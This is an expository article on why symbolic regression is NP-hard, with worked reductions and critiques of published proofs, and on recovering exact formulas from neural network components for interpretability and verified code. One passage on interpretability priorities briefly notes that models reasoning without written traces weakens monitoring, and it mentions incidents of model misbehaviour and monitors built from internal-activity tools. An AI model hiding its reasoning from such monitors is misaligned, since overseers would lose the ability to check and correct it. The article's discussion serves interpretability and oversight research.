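# The NP-hardness of symbolic regression and the recovery of exact formulas from neural networks

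## What it means to write part of a neural network as a formula

Symbolic regression is the search for a mathematical formula that fits given inputs and outputs. Ordinary regression starts with a formula of a chosen shape, such as a straight line, and adjusts the numbers in it. Symbolic regression has to find the shape as well. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) uses gravity as an example. Given measurements of two masses, the distance between them and the force, a good program would rediscover F = G·m₁m₂/r². The paper lists applications in astrophysics, chemistry, economics and medicine, among other fields.

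Some AI researchers hope to apply the same search, or something like it, to a trained neural network. A network is already a mathematical object, and anyone with a copy can inspect every number in it and run it on any input. If a short formula could replace one of its parts, people could read the formula and computers could check it. The obvious obstacle is Virgolin and Pissis's theorem that symbolic regression is NP-hard. What the theorem rules out depends on the task, because fitting data, finding the shortest description of part of a network, and proving that the description equals the part are separate problems that are difficult for different reasons.

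### A small example

Suppose the data consist of three points: x = 1, 2, 3 with y = 2, 6, 12. The first step is to fix a *primitive set*, meaning the operations, variables and constants that formulas may contain. Let it hold +, −, ×, the variable x and the constant 1. One can draw any formula over this set as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. Here is x × (x + 1):

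```
    ×
   / \
  x   +
     / \
    x   1
```

*Formula size* is the number of nodes in the tree, which is five here. A *loss function* measures how far a formula's outputs are from the data, and a common choice is the mean squared error. The three-node formula x × x gives 1, 4 and 9, which miss the data by 1, 2 and 3, so its loss is 14/3, or about 4.7. The five-node formula has a loss of zero, and no smaller formula does.

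Virgolin and Pissis define the problem as finding the formula with the lowest loss among all those that the primitive set can produce. Their definition does not include formula size, but many programs penalize it because people usually want a short formula. Both the strength of that penalty and the primitive set are choices. The set above produces only polynomials with whole-number coefficients, so a search using it cannot find sin x or 0.5x. A perfect fit does not identify a unique formula. For example, x(x + 1) + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also passes through all three points, but at x = 4 it gives 26, while the shorter formula gives 20.

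This primitive set allows 144 different trees of size five, about 650,000 of size eleven and about two trillion of size 21, so most programs only sample them. Genetic programming, the approach for which the computer scientist John Koza is best known, keeps a population of trees, swaps and replaces their branches at random, and retains the ones that fit best. This is a *heuristic search*, which often finds good formulas but cannot guarantee the best one. An *exact method* guarantees the best formula in its search space, but Virgolin and Pissis observe that the exact methods of their day searched only a small subset of all possible formulas, to limit running time.

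### The components of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds another vector to each of them. Interpretability researchers call the running total for each token the residual stream.

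Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For a position t, a head computes a score for every position s up to t, converts the scores into positive weights αₜₛ that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum Σₛ αₜₛ·M·rₛ to the residual stream, where rₛ is the vector at position s and M is a matrix fixed in training. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and consist of neurons, often thousands of them. A simple neuron multiplies each number in the vector r by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and applies a fixed function σ to the total, giving the activation a = σ(w·r + b). Many current models use a gated version, in which the activation is a product of two such terms. In either case, the neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,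 Part 2*).

A *component* is any such part with its own inputs and outputs: a neuron, a head, a whole feed-forward layer. Every component already has a formula, the one just given with its trained weights filled in. For a simple neuron that takes in a vector of 4,096 numbers, the tree has 16,386 nodes. This formula is correct but useless to a reader. The hope is that a much smaller one could replace it, perhaps because most of the weights hardly matter or because they follow a pattern.

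Researchers disagree about whether neurons, heads and layers are the right parts of a network to describe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that they are not a network's natural units, partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

### Two meanings of "exact"

The word "exact" can describe a search or its result. An exact method is guaranteed to return the best formula in its search space. An *exact description* is a formula or program that gives the same output as the component on every input in a stated domain. Neither implies the other, as even a component with two neurons can show.

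Suppose a component built from ReLU neurons computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Someone runs it on the inputs 1, 2 and 3 (each run is a *query*) and gets the outputs 1, 2 and 3. An exhaustive search is guaranteed to find the smallest formula with zero loss on this data, and it correctly returns x. But x is wrong for every negative input. At −1, for example, the component outputs 1, while the formula gives −1. A genetic program with the absolute value among its primitives might instead propose |x|. The program offers no guarantee, but a person can check the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0 by hand and see that |x| equals the component's output for every real number.

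The usual way to fit a formula to part of a network, called *symbolic distillation*, is to record that part's inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression on them. An excellent fit is evidence that the formula matches the part on the recorded inputs, but showing that the two are equal on the rest of the domain requires a separate argument.

### NP, coNP and the level above

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question of whether some formula no longer than the data table fits the table perfectly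 is in NP, because the formula is the proof and a computer can check it by evaluating it on each row.

A *reduction* is a fast translation of any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is *NP-hard* when every problem in NP reduces to it. No algorithm solves all instances of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

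Questions in the class coNP have short proofs when the answer is "no", whereas questions in NP have them when the answer is "yes". Asking whether a formula agrees with a component on every input is a coNP question, at least when the inputs are numbers of fixed precision, as they are in a computer. One input on which the two differ proves that the answer is "no". A "yes" has no obvious short proof, and checking every input is infeasible because a component that takes in ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰ possible inputs.

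The combined problem is to decide whether some formula of at most k nodes agrees with this component on every input. Someone who guesses the right formula still has to show that it agrees on every input, which is the coNP question again. Problems of deciding whether there is a short object that passes a test on all inputs make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains both NP and coNP, and complexity theorists generally believe that it is larger than either.

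These labels all describe the worst case as instances grow without limit. A particular network is one instance, and a hardness theorem implies nothing about how long that instance will take. Even large instances of NP-hard problems can be manageable. Deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true is the textbook NP-hard problem, yet Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) report in *Provably Safe Systems* that by 2000, engineers routinely used solvers for it to check chip designs. But a problem of fixed size can still be impractical to solve, as the two trillion trees of size 21 suggest.

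### The proposal to replace networks with verified code

Something like exact description has been an aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, from early on. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 statement of that aim by Elhage and colleagues, who compared the work to turning program binaries into readable source code. They hoped this would explain known safety problems and perhaps reveal others in advance.

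Formulas also help guard against explanations that are plausible but misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to show social emotions in a dead fish. The paper proposes testing each explanation statistically against explicit alternatives. A formula can be tested more strictly, since it makes a definite prediction for every input and a single wrong output refutes it as an exact description.

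Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, want to go much further and run powerful AI systems only as *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. They divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge that the task needs, writing the specification, writing code to meet it, and proving that the code does. Machine learning already does the first step better than people can for many tasks, but it leaves the result inside a network. Humans, with AI assistance, would keep control of the specification. Writing the code and proving that it meets the specification are the hard steps.

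Tegmark and Omohundro base their case for the third step on a distinction between learning and execution. A network's output varies smoothly with its weights, so training can improve it a little at a time, which isn't possible when searching through all possible Python programs. This advantage ends with training. The trained network is then only one way, a parallel one, of carrying out its computation, and they expect conventional software to do the same job with no loss of performance. A model could write what it has learned as code, but they worry that this may require an AI already as capable as the ones the method is supposed to make safe. Alternatively, a second AI with full access to the first one's weights could extract the algorithm by automated mechanistic interpretability. As a first benchmark, they suggest training a network to sort lists and then recovering the algorithm it learned.

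For the fourth step, they rely on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but a checker for the Metamath proof language takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They add that splitting a proof into two halves of length n cuts the search from about 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. In 2023 they conceded that fully automatic verification of code did not yet exist. It has come closer since then. Anthropic reports, in a post listed on its *Frontier Red Team* page, that language models are making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale.

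The third step is the weaker part of the argument. Even though a network has no special advantage in execution, what it has learned may not fit into a program short enough to read. Sorting does, but people already had short programs for sorting. Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace the networks because they consider the insides of language models too messy for easy formal verification. An extraction tool would have to deal with the same mess. Their argument from Gödel's completeness theorem has a similar gap. They correctly say that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. However, a proof that runs through every state of the machine also counts, and it may be too long for anyone to store.

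The plan is easier than it first appears because code that replaces a network has to satisfy its specification but need not equal the network on every input. Equality becomes essential when the network stays in use and people rely on the formula to predict what the network will do.

### How far complete understanding has come

The extraction step needs something close to a full account of a network's mechanisms, and two of the best-known industrial interpretability teams have stopped making that their main goal. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", now gives priority to work likely to help AI safety at once or within six to 18 months. The change is partly due to urgency, since models increasingly solve problems without writing out their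 reasoning, which makes monitoring that reasoning less effective, and the team has had real incidents of misbehaviour to investigate. Lindsey also reports that a complete account has proved difficult to reach, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text are making progress. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as Smith, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

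These are decisions about where to spend effort, and they do not show that complete descriptions are impossible. The surveys are similarly cautious. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does and testing the descriptions. In January 2025 they judged that the field still had a long way to go. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues find that explanations are often incomplete. Researchers may establish that one internal pathway contributes to a behaviour without knowing how many others do. Most current methods for finding the subnetwork behind a behaviour account for the choice of a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. Barez and colleagues regard these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. The algorithms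 for modular arithmetic and integer addition in their history of the field come from toy models.

Cammarata takes a more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for hopelessly tangled neurons. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob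 Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood share of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

The two percentages are so far apart partly because they measure different things. One of Cammarata's neurons detects references to the Titanic and responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. This description is informative and may well be right, but an audit of what neurons are for doesn't include the exact size of each activation. A formula for the same neuron would have to give that size for every vector that can reach it, including the weak activations that the label "Titanic" covers only loosely.

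## The proof that fitting a formula to data is NP-hard

Researchers had long assumed that symbolic regression is NP-hard, and at least one paper stated it as fact without a proof. Virgolin and Pissis published a proof in October 2022. It takes about a page because it needs only one operation and one row of data, but this simplicity also limits what the theorem covers.

### The problem and its yes-or-no version

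Virgolin and Pissis look for the formula f, of any length, that has the lowest loss among those the primitive set can produce. Each row of the data table gives values for the input variables x₁, …, x_d, called features, and a label y, and adds |y − f(x)|ʳ to the loss. Setting r = 1 gives the absolute error and r = 2 the squared error, while r = 0 stands for the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for an exact match and 1 otherwise.

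Each problem instance includes both the data and a primitive set. An algorithm for this version of symbolic regression must therefore handle any primitive set, so proving the problem NP-hard for one kind of primitive set is enough to prove it NP-hard in general.

Virgolin and Pissis turn the search into a yes-or-no question by adding a threshold ε and asking whether any formula in the search space has a loss below ε. Anyone who could quickly find the best formula could also quickly answer this question by computing that formula's loss and comparing it with ε, so if the question is hard to answer, the search is hard too.

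### The reduction, with numbers

The proof starts from unbounded subset sum, which is known to be NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP). Given whole numbers w₁, …, w_k and a target t, the problem is to decide whether one can reach exactly t by adding up the numbers, using each as often as one likes. This is the same as deciding whether one can pay an exact amount with coins of certain values, given an unlimited supply of each.

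This problem can be turned into symbolic regression using a table with a single row. The numbers w₁, …, w_k are the values of k features, and t is the label. The primitive set contains the features and addition, with no constants, and ε = 1. Every formula is a sum in which feature x_j appears some number of times m_j, so its output on the row is m₁w₁ + … + m_k w_k. This is always a whole number, so any formula that doesn't output t is off by at least 1 and has a loss of at least 1. A loss below 1 therefore means that the formula outputs exactly t, so the two questions have the same answer. Writing out the table takes hardly longer than reading the original numbers.

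If the features have the values 6, 10 and 15, the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ fits a label of 31, but no formula fits a label of 29. Since 29 is odd and the other two values are even, the sum would need an odd number of 15s. Three 15s exceed 29, and one 15 leaves 14, which is not a sum of 6s and 10s. The best formulas give 28 (three 6s and a 10) or 30 (two 15s), both with a loss of 1, so the answer is "no".

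A label of 60 has six solutions:

- ten 6s
- five 6s and three 10s
- six 10s
- five 6s and two 15s
- three 10s and two 15s
- four 15s

All six have zero loss, so they are equally good under the definition. Written as trees, they range from 7 nodes for the four 15s to 19 nodes for the ten 6s. They are also different functions. On a new row with the values 1, 2 and 3, adding four copies of x₃ gives 12, while adding ten copies of x₁ gives 10.

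### Arbitrary constants

Most symbolic regression programs also allow constants in their formulas. With a single row, that would break the reduction, because the constant t alone fits perfectly. Virgolin and Pissis fix this in a corollary by adding a second row in which every feature and the label are zero. A formula now has the form c + m₁x₁ + … + m_k x_k and outputs c on the new row, so a perfect fit requires c = 0 and the problem is subset sum again.

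Virgolin and Pissis's July 2022 preprint requires zero loss, so its proof ends there. The published version uses a positive threshold, so it also has to rule out constants that spread an error over both rows. For the label 29, the formula 0.5 + 3x₁ + x₂ gives 28.5 on one row and 0.5 on the other. Both are off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 1/4, and no formula does better. The published threshold is 2⁻ʳ, which is 1/4 for squared error, and the loss must be strictly below it, so the answer is still "no". For the 0–1 loss, the threshold is mistakenly 1. The constant 0 always fits the second row, so its average loss is at most 1/2 and every instance would get a "yes". A threshold of 1/2 fixes this.

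### Whether the problem is in NP

Virgolin and Pissis also state that the yes-or-no version belongs to NP, with the formula itself as the short proof, but the formula can be exponentially longer than the instance. For example, if the only feature has the value 1 and the label is 2¹⁰⁰, the label takes 101 binary digits to write, but the only sum that fits has 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

If addition is the only operation, the proof of a "yes" answer can list how often each feature occurs instead of writing out the sum. Wojtczak (2018) uses this argument for subset sum in *On Strong NP-Completeness of Rational Problems*, where no multiplicity can exceed t/w_j, so each is short in binary. The instances that the reduction produces are therefore in NP.

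Other primitives may offer no such shortcut. *Generation Problems* (Böhler, Glaßer and colleagues, 2004) studies whether repeated use of one fixed binary operation can produce a target string from given strings, which amounts to symbolic regression with one row, one operation and zero loss. It proves that answering this question can take exponential time for one class of operations that are themselves quick to compute. Even for x² + 2y, the paper leaves open whether the problem is in NP. Similar difficulty arises without large numbers. *Efficient enumeration of solutions produced by closure operations* (2017) treats the version with many rows and only a few possible values per cell. With three values, a suitable binary operation makes the problem NP-hard, and for some associative operations it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. If the PSPACE-complete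 cases were in NP, NP would equal PSPACE, which few theorists believe.

So the general claim that the problem is in NP is probably false. The hardness theorem does not depend on that claim, because proving NP-hardness requires only the reduction.

### Small numbers and large ones

Subset sum with small numbers is easy. Start by marking 0 as reachable, then go through the totals 1, 2, 3 and so on up to t, marking a total s if s − 6, s − 10 or s − 15 already has a mark. For the example, the marked totals up to 31 are

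0, 6, 10, 12, 15, 16, 18, 20, 21, 22, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28, 30, 31.

The total 29 is unmarked because 23, 19 and 14 are all unmarked. The total 31 is marked because 25 is, and tracing the marks back from 31 to 25, 15 and 0 recovers the sum 6 + 10 + 15. This method, a simple case of dynamic programming, needs at most k look-ups for each total, or about k × t in all, which is 93 here.

The count k × t can grow exponentially with the length of the input, because complexity theory measures a number's length in digits. A target of 10¹⁰⁰ has only 101 digits but would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ look-ups. A problem is *weakly* NP-hard if its hardness depends on such large numbers, and *strongly* NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when the value of every number is at most polynomial in the length of the input. Subset sum with whole numbers is only weakly NP-hard, so the reduction from it proves only weak hardness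 for symbolic regression.

In real data, for example, someone might record 100 features and a label to the nearest thousandth, all positive and below 10,000. Multiplying these values by 1,000 gives whole numbers below ten million, so the method above needs about a billion look-ups, which a laptop can do in seconds. For the problem to be hard, the number of features has to grow as well. If that number is fixed, an algorithm that Hendrik Lenstra published in 1983 solves these one-row instances in polynomial time, however large the values are. The gravity example has three input variables, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be hard.

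The proof also relies on finding a total that equals the target exactly. Wojtczak points out that subset sum has a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, which quickly finds a total that does not exceed the target and is within any chosen margin, say 1%, of the best such total. An approximation like this would often be enough for a scientist with noisy measurements.

It would be wrong to conclude that symbolic regression is only weakly hard. More rows can do the work of the large numbers. In the exact cover problem, one of the 21 that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972, the input is a collection of sets, and the question is whether some of them together contain every element exactly once. Give each element a row and each set a feature, write 1 where the set contains the element and 0 where it doesn't, and make every label 1. For the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}, the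 table is:

| Element | x_A | x_B | x_C | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formula x_A + x_C fits every row, and A and C are an exact cover. In general, a sum of features fits perfectly exactly when the corresponding sets cover each element exactly once. Every entry is 0 or 1, so symbolic regression with addition alone is strongly NP-hard.

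One row of data is enough for strong NP-hardness if the features can be fractions, because Wojtczak proves that subset sum with fractions is strongly NP-complete. The proof uses fractions whose denominators are products of different primes. Each fraction is short to write, but their common denominator is huge, and a single equation between them can enforce many separate conditions. Measurements are normally finite decimals, which don't have this effect because multiplying by a power of ten turns them into whole numbers of moderate length.

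### How other operations change the problem

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that the 2022 proof allows only linear sums such as 3x + 5, whereas real applications need formulas like sin(x² + 2x³). The theorem still holds, because an algorithm that works for every primitive set must also work for this restricted one, so a hard special case makes the general problem hard. Whether the problem is also hard for a fixed, richer set depends on the set, because extra operations can make a target easier to reach.

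The one-row reduction still works when multiplication is allowed. The product of two positive whole numbers is one of them added repeatedly, so any total that can be made from 6, 10 and 15 with + and × can also be made with + alone. The problem therefore remains NP-hard for a primitive set that produces nonlinear formulas.

If subtraction is allowed, 29 can be written as 10 + 10 + 15 − 6. In general, the features can then reach every multiple of their greatest common divisor, which Euclid's algorithm finds quickly. With many rows, one can still decide in polynomial time whether a perfect fit exists by solving a system of linear equations in integers. If there is no perfect fit, however, finding the formula with the lowest squared error is the closest vector problem. This is the problem of finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point, and it has long been known to be NP-hard.

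If the set contains +, × and arbitrary constants, the problem as Virgolin and Pissis define it becomes easy. One can combine the features into a single number that differs between rows with different inputs, then use the textbook formula for a polynomial through given points. This takes polynomial time and gives zero loss unless two rows have the same inputs but different labels, in which case the polynomial can pass through their average label to minimize squared error. Adding sin or ÷ to the set cannot make the problem harder. The resulting formula is of little use, though, because it is about as long as the data and fits every error in them.

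For such primitive sets, the practical problem is difficult because the formula must be short, but the theorem neither limits nor penalizes size. Later papers tend to overlook this. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) defines symbolic regression as minimizing squared error plus a complexity penalty λ·C(f), and cites the 2022 proof for the hardness of the problem "in this general form". That is defensible if λ can be zero, which is how Virgolin and Pissis justify leaving out the penalty. But the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard when λ is positive, which requires a different argument.

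Virgolin and Pissis sketch one hardness result for polynomials with constants. They combine the 0–1 loss with a penalty that forbids any degree above some k, so existing hardness results for linear classifiers and error-correcting codes carry over. The result depends on the choice of loss, because with squared error and a fixed maximum degree, fitting a polynomial is ordinary linear regression, which takes polynomial time.

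### Using each number once

There are more complete results for a related puzzle. In the 24 Game, players combine the numbers on four cards, using each once, to make 24. Alcock, Asif and colleagues (2020), in *Arithmetic Expression Construction*, study the general version with n numbers and any target. In the terms used here, it is symbolic regression with one row and zero loss in which every feature must appear exactly once, so every formula has 2n − 1 nodes. Lynch and Weng (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Arithmetic Expressions With and Without Parentheses*, add a version without parentheses, where multiplication and division come before addition and subtraction. Some of their results are:

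| Operations | Any parentheses (Alcock and colleagues) | No parentheses (Lynch and Weng) |
|---|---|---|
| + | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| − | weakly NP-complete | polynomial time |
| × | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| ÷ | strongly NP-complete | polynomial time |
| +, − | weakly NP-complete | weakly NP-complete |
| ×, ÷ | strongly NP-complete | strongly NP-complete |
| +, −, ×, ÷ | weakly NP-complete | weakly NP-complete |

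With addition alone, every formula gives the same total, so there is nothing to decide. With division alone, the parentheses determine which numbers end up above the fraction line and which below. Even small numbers have exponentially large products, so a table of reachable values no longer helps. Without parentheses, as in a ÷ b ÷ c, only the first number is above the line, so one can try each number there in turn. Some of the "weakly" entries may understate the difficulty, because for several combinations nobody has ruled out strong hardness.

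These theorems cover all four arithmetic operations, but they don't transfer directly to symbolic regression, where a formula can repeat a feature or leave it out. For example, with the numbers 6, 10 and 15, the expression 10 + 10 + 15 − 6 breaks the rules of the puzzle because it uses 10 twice.

### The proof by symbol graph

Song and colleagues give their own proof, meant to cover all mathematical expressions. It uses a *symbol graph*, a layered network of vertices. The top vertex is summation, several levels below it hold operations such as +, × and sin, and the leaves are the variables and constants. Each operation links to everything in the next level and to all the leaves. A formula is a tree within this graph, in which a sin vertex has one branch below it and a × vertex has two.

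Song and colleagues relate this to the degree-constrained Steiner arborescence problem, which is NP-hard. Its input is a graph with one-way links, a weight on each link and a few marked vertices called terminals. The task is to find the lightest tree that grows from a given root and connects all the terminals without exceeding a limit on the number of links at each vertex. They choose the weights in the symbol graph so that the weights along a formula's tree add up to the formula's output. For x₁ × x₂ with x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 10, the links to the leaves weigh 6 and 10, and the link to the × vertex weighs 60 − (6 + 10) = 44, for a total of 60. Finding a formula with output Y thus becomes finding a tree of weight Y, and they conclude that symbolic regression is NP-hard.

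The reduction by Song and colleagues runs in the wrong direction. To show that symbolic regression is at least as hard as the Steiner problem, one must turn every Steiner instance into a symbolic regression instance with the same answer. Song and colleagues instead turn symbolic regression into a Steiner problem on one special kind of graph. At best, this shows that a program for Steiner trees could also find formulas. It does not show that finding formulas is hard, because many easy questions can be rewritten as instances of hard problems. For example, "does this list contain the number 7?" can be expressed as a question about whether a logical formula is satisfiable. In the final step of their proof, they assert that a Steiner instance can be transformed into symbolic regression in polynomial time, but they do not explain how. Given an arbitrary graph with arbitrary weights, it is unclear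 what the primitives and the data table should be.

Even the translation the proof does give is incomplete. In a Steiner problem each link has one fixed weight, but in the symbol graph the weight of the link to × depends on the leaves below it. The link weighs 44 if the leaves are 6 and 10, and 125 if they are 10 and 15, so the proof assigns it a set of possible weights. The general construction also has only two terminals, the root and one variable. In an ordinary graph with non-negative weights, the lightest tree joining two terminals is a shortest path, which is easy to find.

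The 2022 proof is therefore the one to rely on, although the 2025 thesis *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* cites the two together as establishing NP-hardness.

### Later results

*How Hard Is Science?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines why symbolic regression software so often succeeds even though the problem is NP-hard. It uses parameterized complexity, which measures how running time depends on a chosen feature of the input as well as on the input's length. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a parameter p if some algorithm solves it in time g(p) times a polynomial in the input length. The function g may grow very fast, but the degree of the polynomial does not depend on p.

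Symbolic regression is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the depth of the formula or the size of its tree. This follows for a fixed primitive set because the number of formulas up to a given size does not depend on the data, and a computer can test each one on every row. When the parameter is the number of variables or the number of primitives that the formula uses, the problem is W[1]-hard, which is strong evidence that no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm exists. Choosing the relevant variables from a long list can thus remain hard even if the formula needs only a few. The paper also proves that some forms of approximation are hard.

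## Finding the shortest formula, from a table of values or from a network's weights

A trained network needs no fitting, because its weights already give an exact, though very long, formula for every component. The reduction from subset sum shows that zero loss can be hard to reach, but the network's own formula has zero loss. The remaining task is to shorten that formula without changing its outputs. The yes-or-no version of this task is to decide whether some formula of size at most s computes the same function.

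How hard it is to find the shortest formula depends on whether one starts with the outputs for some of the inputs, a complete table of outputs, or a formula or network that computes them. Complexity theorists have mostly studied Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are bits. Their results matter for neural networks because a computer stores every number in a network with a fixed number of bits and does its arithmetic with logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A neural network running on a computer is therefore also a very large Boolean circuit, which is a network of these gates.

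### Twenty binary inputs

A function that outputs 1 if at least one of its 20 binary inputs is 1 can be written as the OR of 20 variables, a formula whose tree has 39 nodes. Its table of values has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. An algorithm whose number of steps is the square of its input's length takes about 1,500 steps on the formula and about a trillion on the table, but both count as polynomial time. Each additional variable adds two nodes to the formula and doubles the table, so going through every row takes time linear in the size of the table but exponential in the size of the formula.

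Checking a candidate against a table requires running it on each row, which takes time polynomial in the table's size, so the size question is in NP. If the starting point is the 39-node formula instead, the check has to show that the candidate agrees with it on all inputs. That is a coNP question, and it moves the size question up to Σ₂ᵖ.

| Starting point | Length for 20 binary inputs | Checking a candidate | Complexity of the size question |
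|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for m of the inputs | m rows | Run it on m rows | NP-complete |
| Full-length table with blanks | 1,048,576 rows | Run it on every filled row | NP-complete under randomized reductions |
| Complete table | 1,048,576 rows | Run it on every row | In NP; NP-completeness open |
| Formula | 39 nodes in the example | Show that it agrees on all inputs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The label is higher because "fast" has a stricter meaning when the problem's input is short, not because having the formula is a disadvantage. With 20 inputs, the difference hardly matters in practice, since anyone who has the formula can write out the table with about a million evaluations and continue from there. For a component that takes in ten 32-bit numbers, nobody could ever write out the table, so the network itself is the only complete description available.

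### Outputs for some of the inputs

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define the *partial minimum circuit size problem* as deciding, given a list of input-output pairs and a number s, whether some circuit of size at most s reproduces the whole list. A circuit can use a gate's output several times, whereas a formula has to repeat the part that computes it, but this difference doesn't affect the simplest hardness proof.

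That proof starts from set cover, another of Karp's NP-complete problems. Given a collection of sets, it asks whether k of them together contain every element, with overlaps allowed. For the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {1, 3}, two are enough and one is not. To turn this into a list of examples, give each set a variable and each element a row with the output 1, then add a row of zeros with the output 0:

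| Row | x_A | x_B | x_C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Element 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Element 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fitting the list is easy, because the OR of all three variables fits it. The shorter formula x_A OR x_B also fits, because A and B cover every element. No formula that uses only x_A can fit, whatever its operations, because x_A is 0 both for element 3 and in the extra row. The formula would give the same output for both rows, but the list requires different outputs. In general, the variables in any formula that fits must correspond to sets that form a cover, and the OR of the variables for any cover fits. The shortest formula therefore has as many variables as the smallest cover has sets.

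The same argument works for symbolic regression with numbers. The primitive set must contain the maximum, which acts as OR on zeros and ones, and its other operations can be anything with at most two inputs. If the smallest cover has k sets, the smallest formula with zero loss has exactly 2k − 1 nodes. The problem is also hard when size is penalized instead of limited. A formula whose variables miss an element gives the same output for inputs with targets 0 and 1, so its total squared error is at least 1/2. If the penalty per node is small enough, the reduction in size never makes up for this error. This fills the gap that the subset-sum proof leaves for short formulas.

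Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, credit a 2020 paper by Ilango, Loff and Oliveira with proving the partial problem NP-hard by a reduction from set cover. They also point out that such a reduction can't show that it is hard to find a formula within, say, 100 times the minimum size, because set cover is easy to approximate. Repeatedly taking the set that contains the most uncovered elements gives a cover at most about ln m times the minimum size, where m is the number of elements.

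Hardness is more difficult to prove when the table has a row for every possible input, with some outputs left blank and free to take any value. The set-cover reduction no longer works because a collection of 50 sets needs 50 variables, so the table would have 2⁵⁰ rows, too many to write out, even if only a few dozen had outputs. A reduction has to fit an instance of length N into a function with only about log₂ N variables. Shuichi Hirahara managed this in 2022 with a randomized reduction, a translation that may make random choices and must preserve the answer with high probability. Cavalar and colleagues report that the problem remains hard even if one only wants the size to within a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of variables.

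### A complete table

When the table has no blanks, this is the *minimum circuit size problem*. The task is to decide, given all 2ⁿ outputs of a function of n bits, whether a circuit of size at most s computes it. Goldberg and colleagues present this as a question about compression. For 20 inputs, the column of outputs is a string of 1,048,576 bits, or 128 kilobytes, and a small circuit is a compressed version of that string from which one can read any bit without unpacking the rest.

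For almost every table of values, no short formula exists, so no search can find one. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions from 20 bits to one bit, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them can be described in 1,000 bits or fewer. The weights of a network component with many inputs are already far shorter than its table, but even its shortest description may be too long to read.

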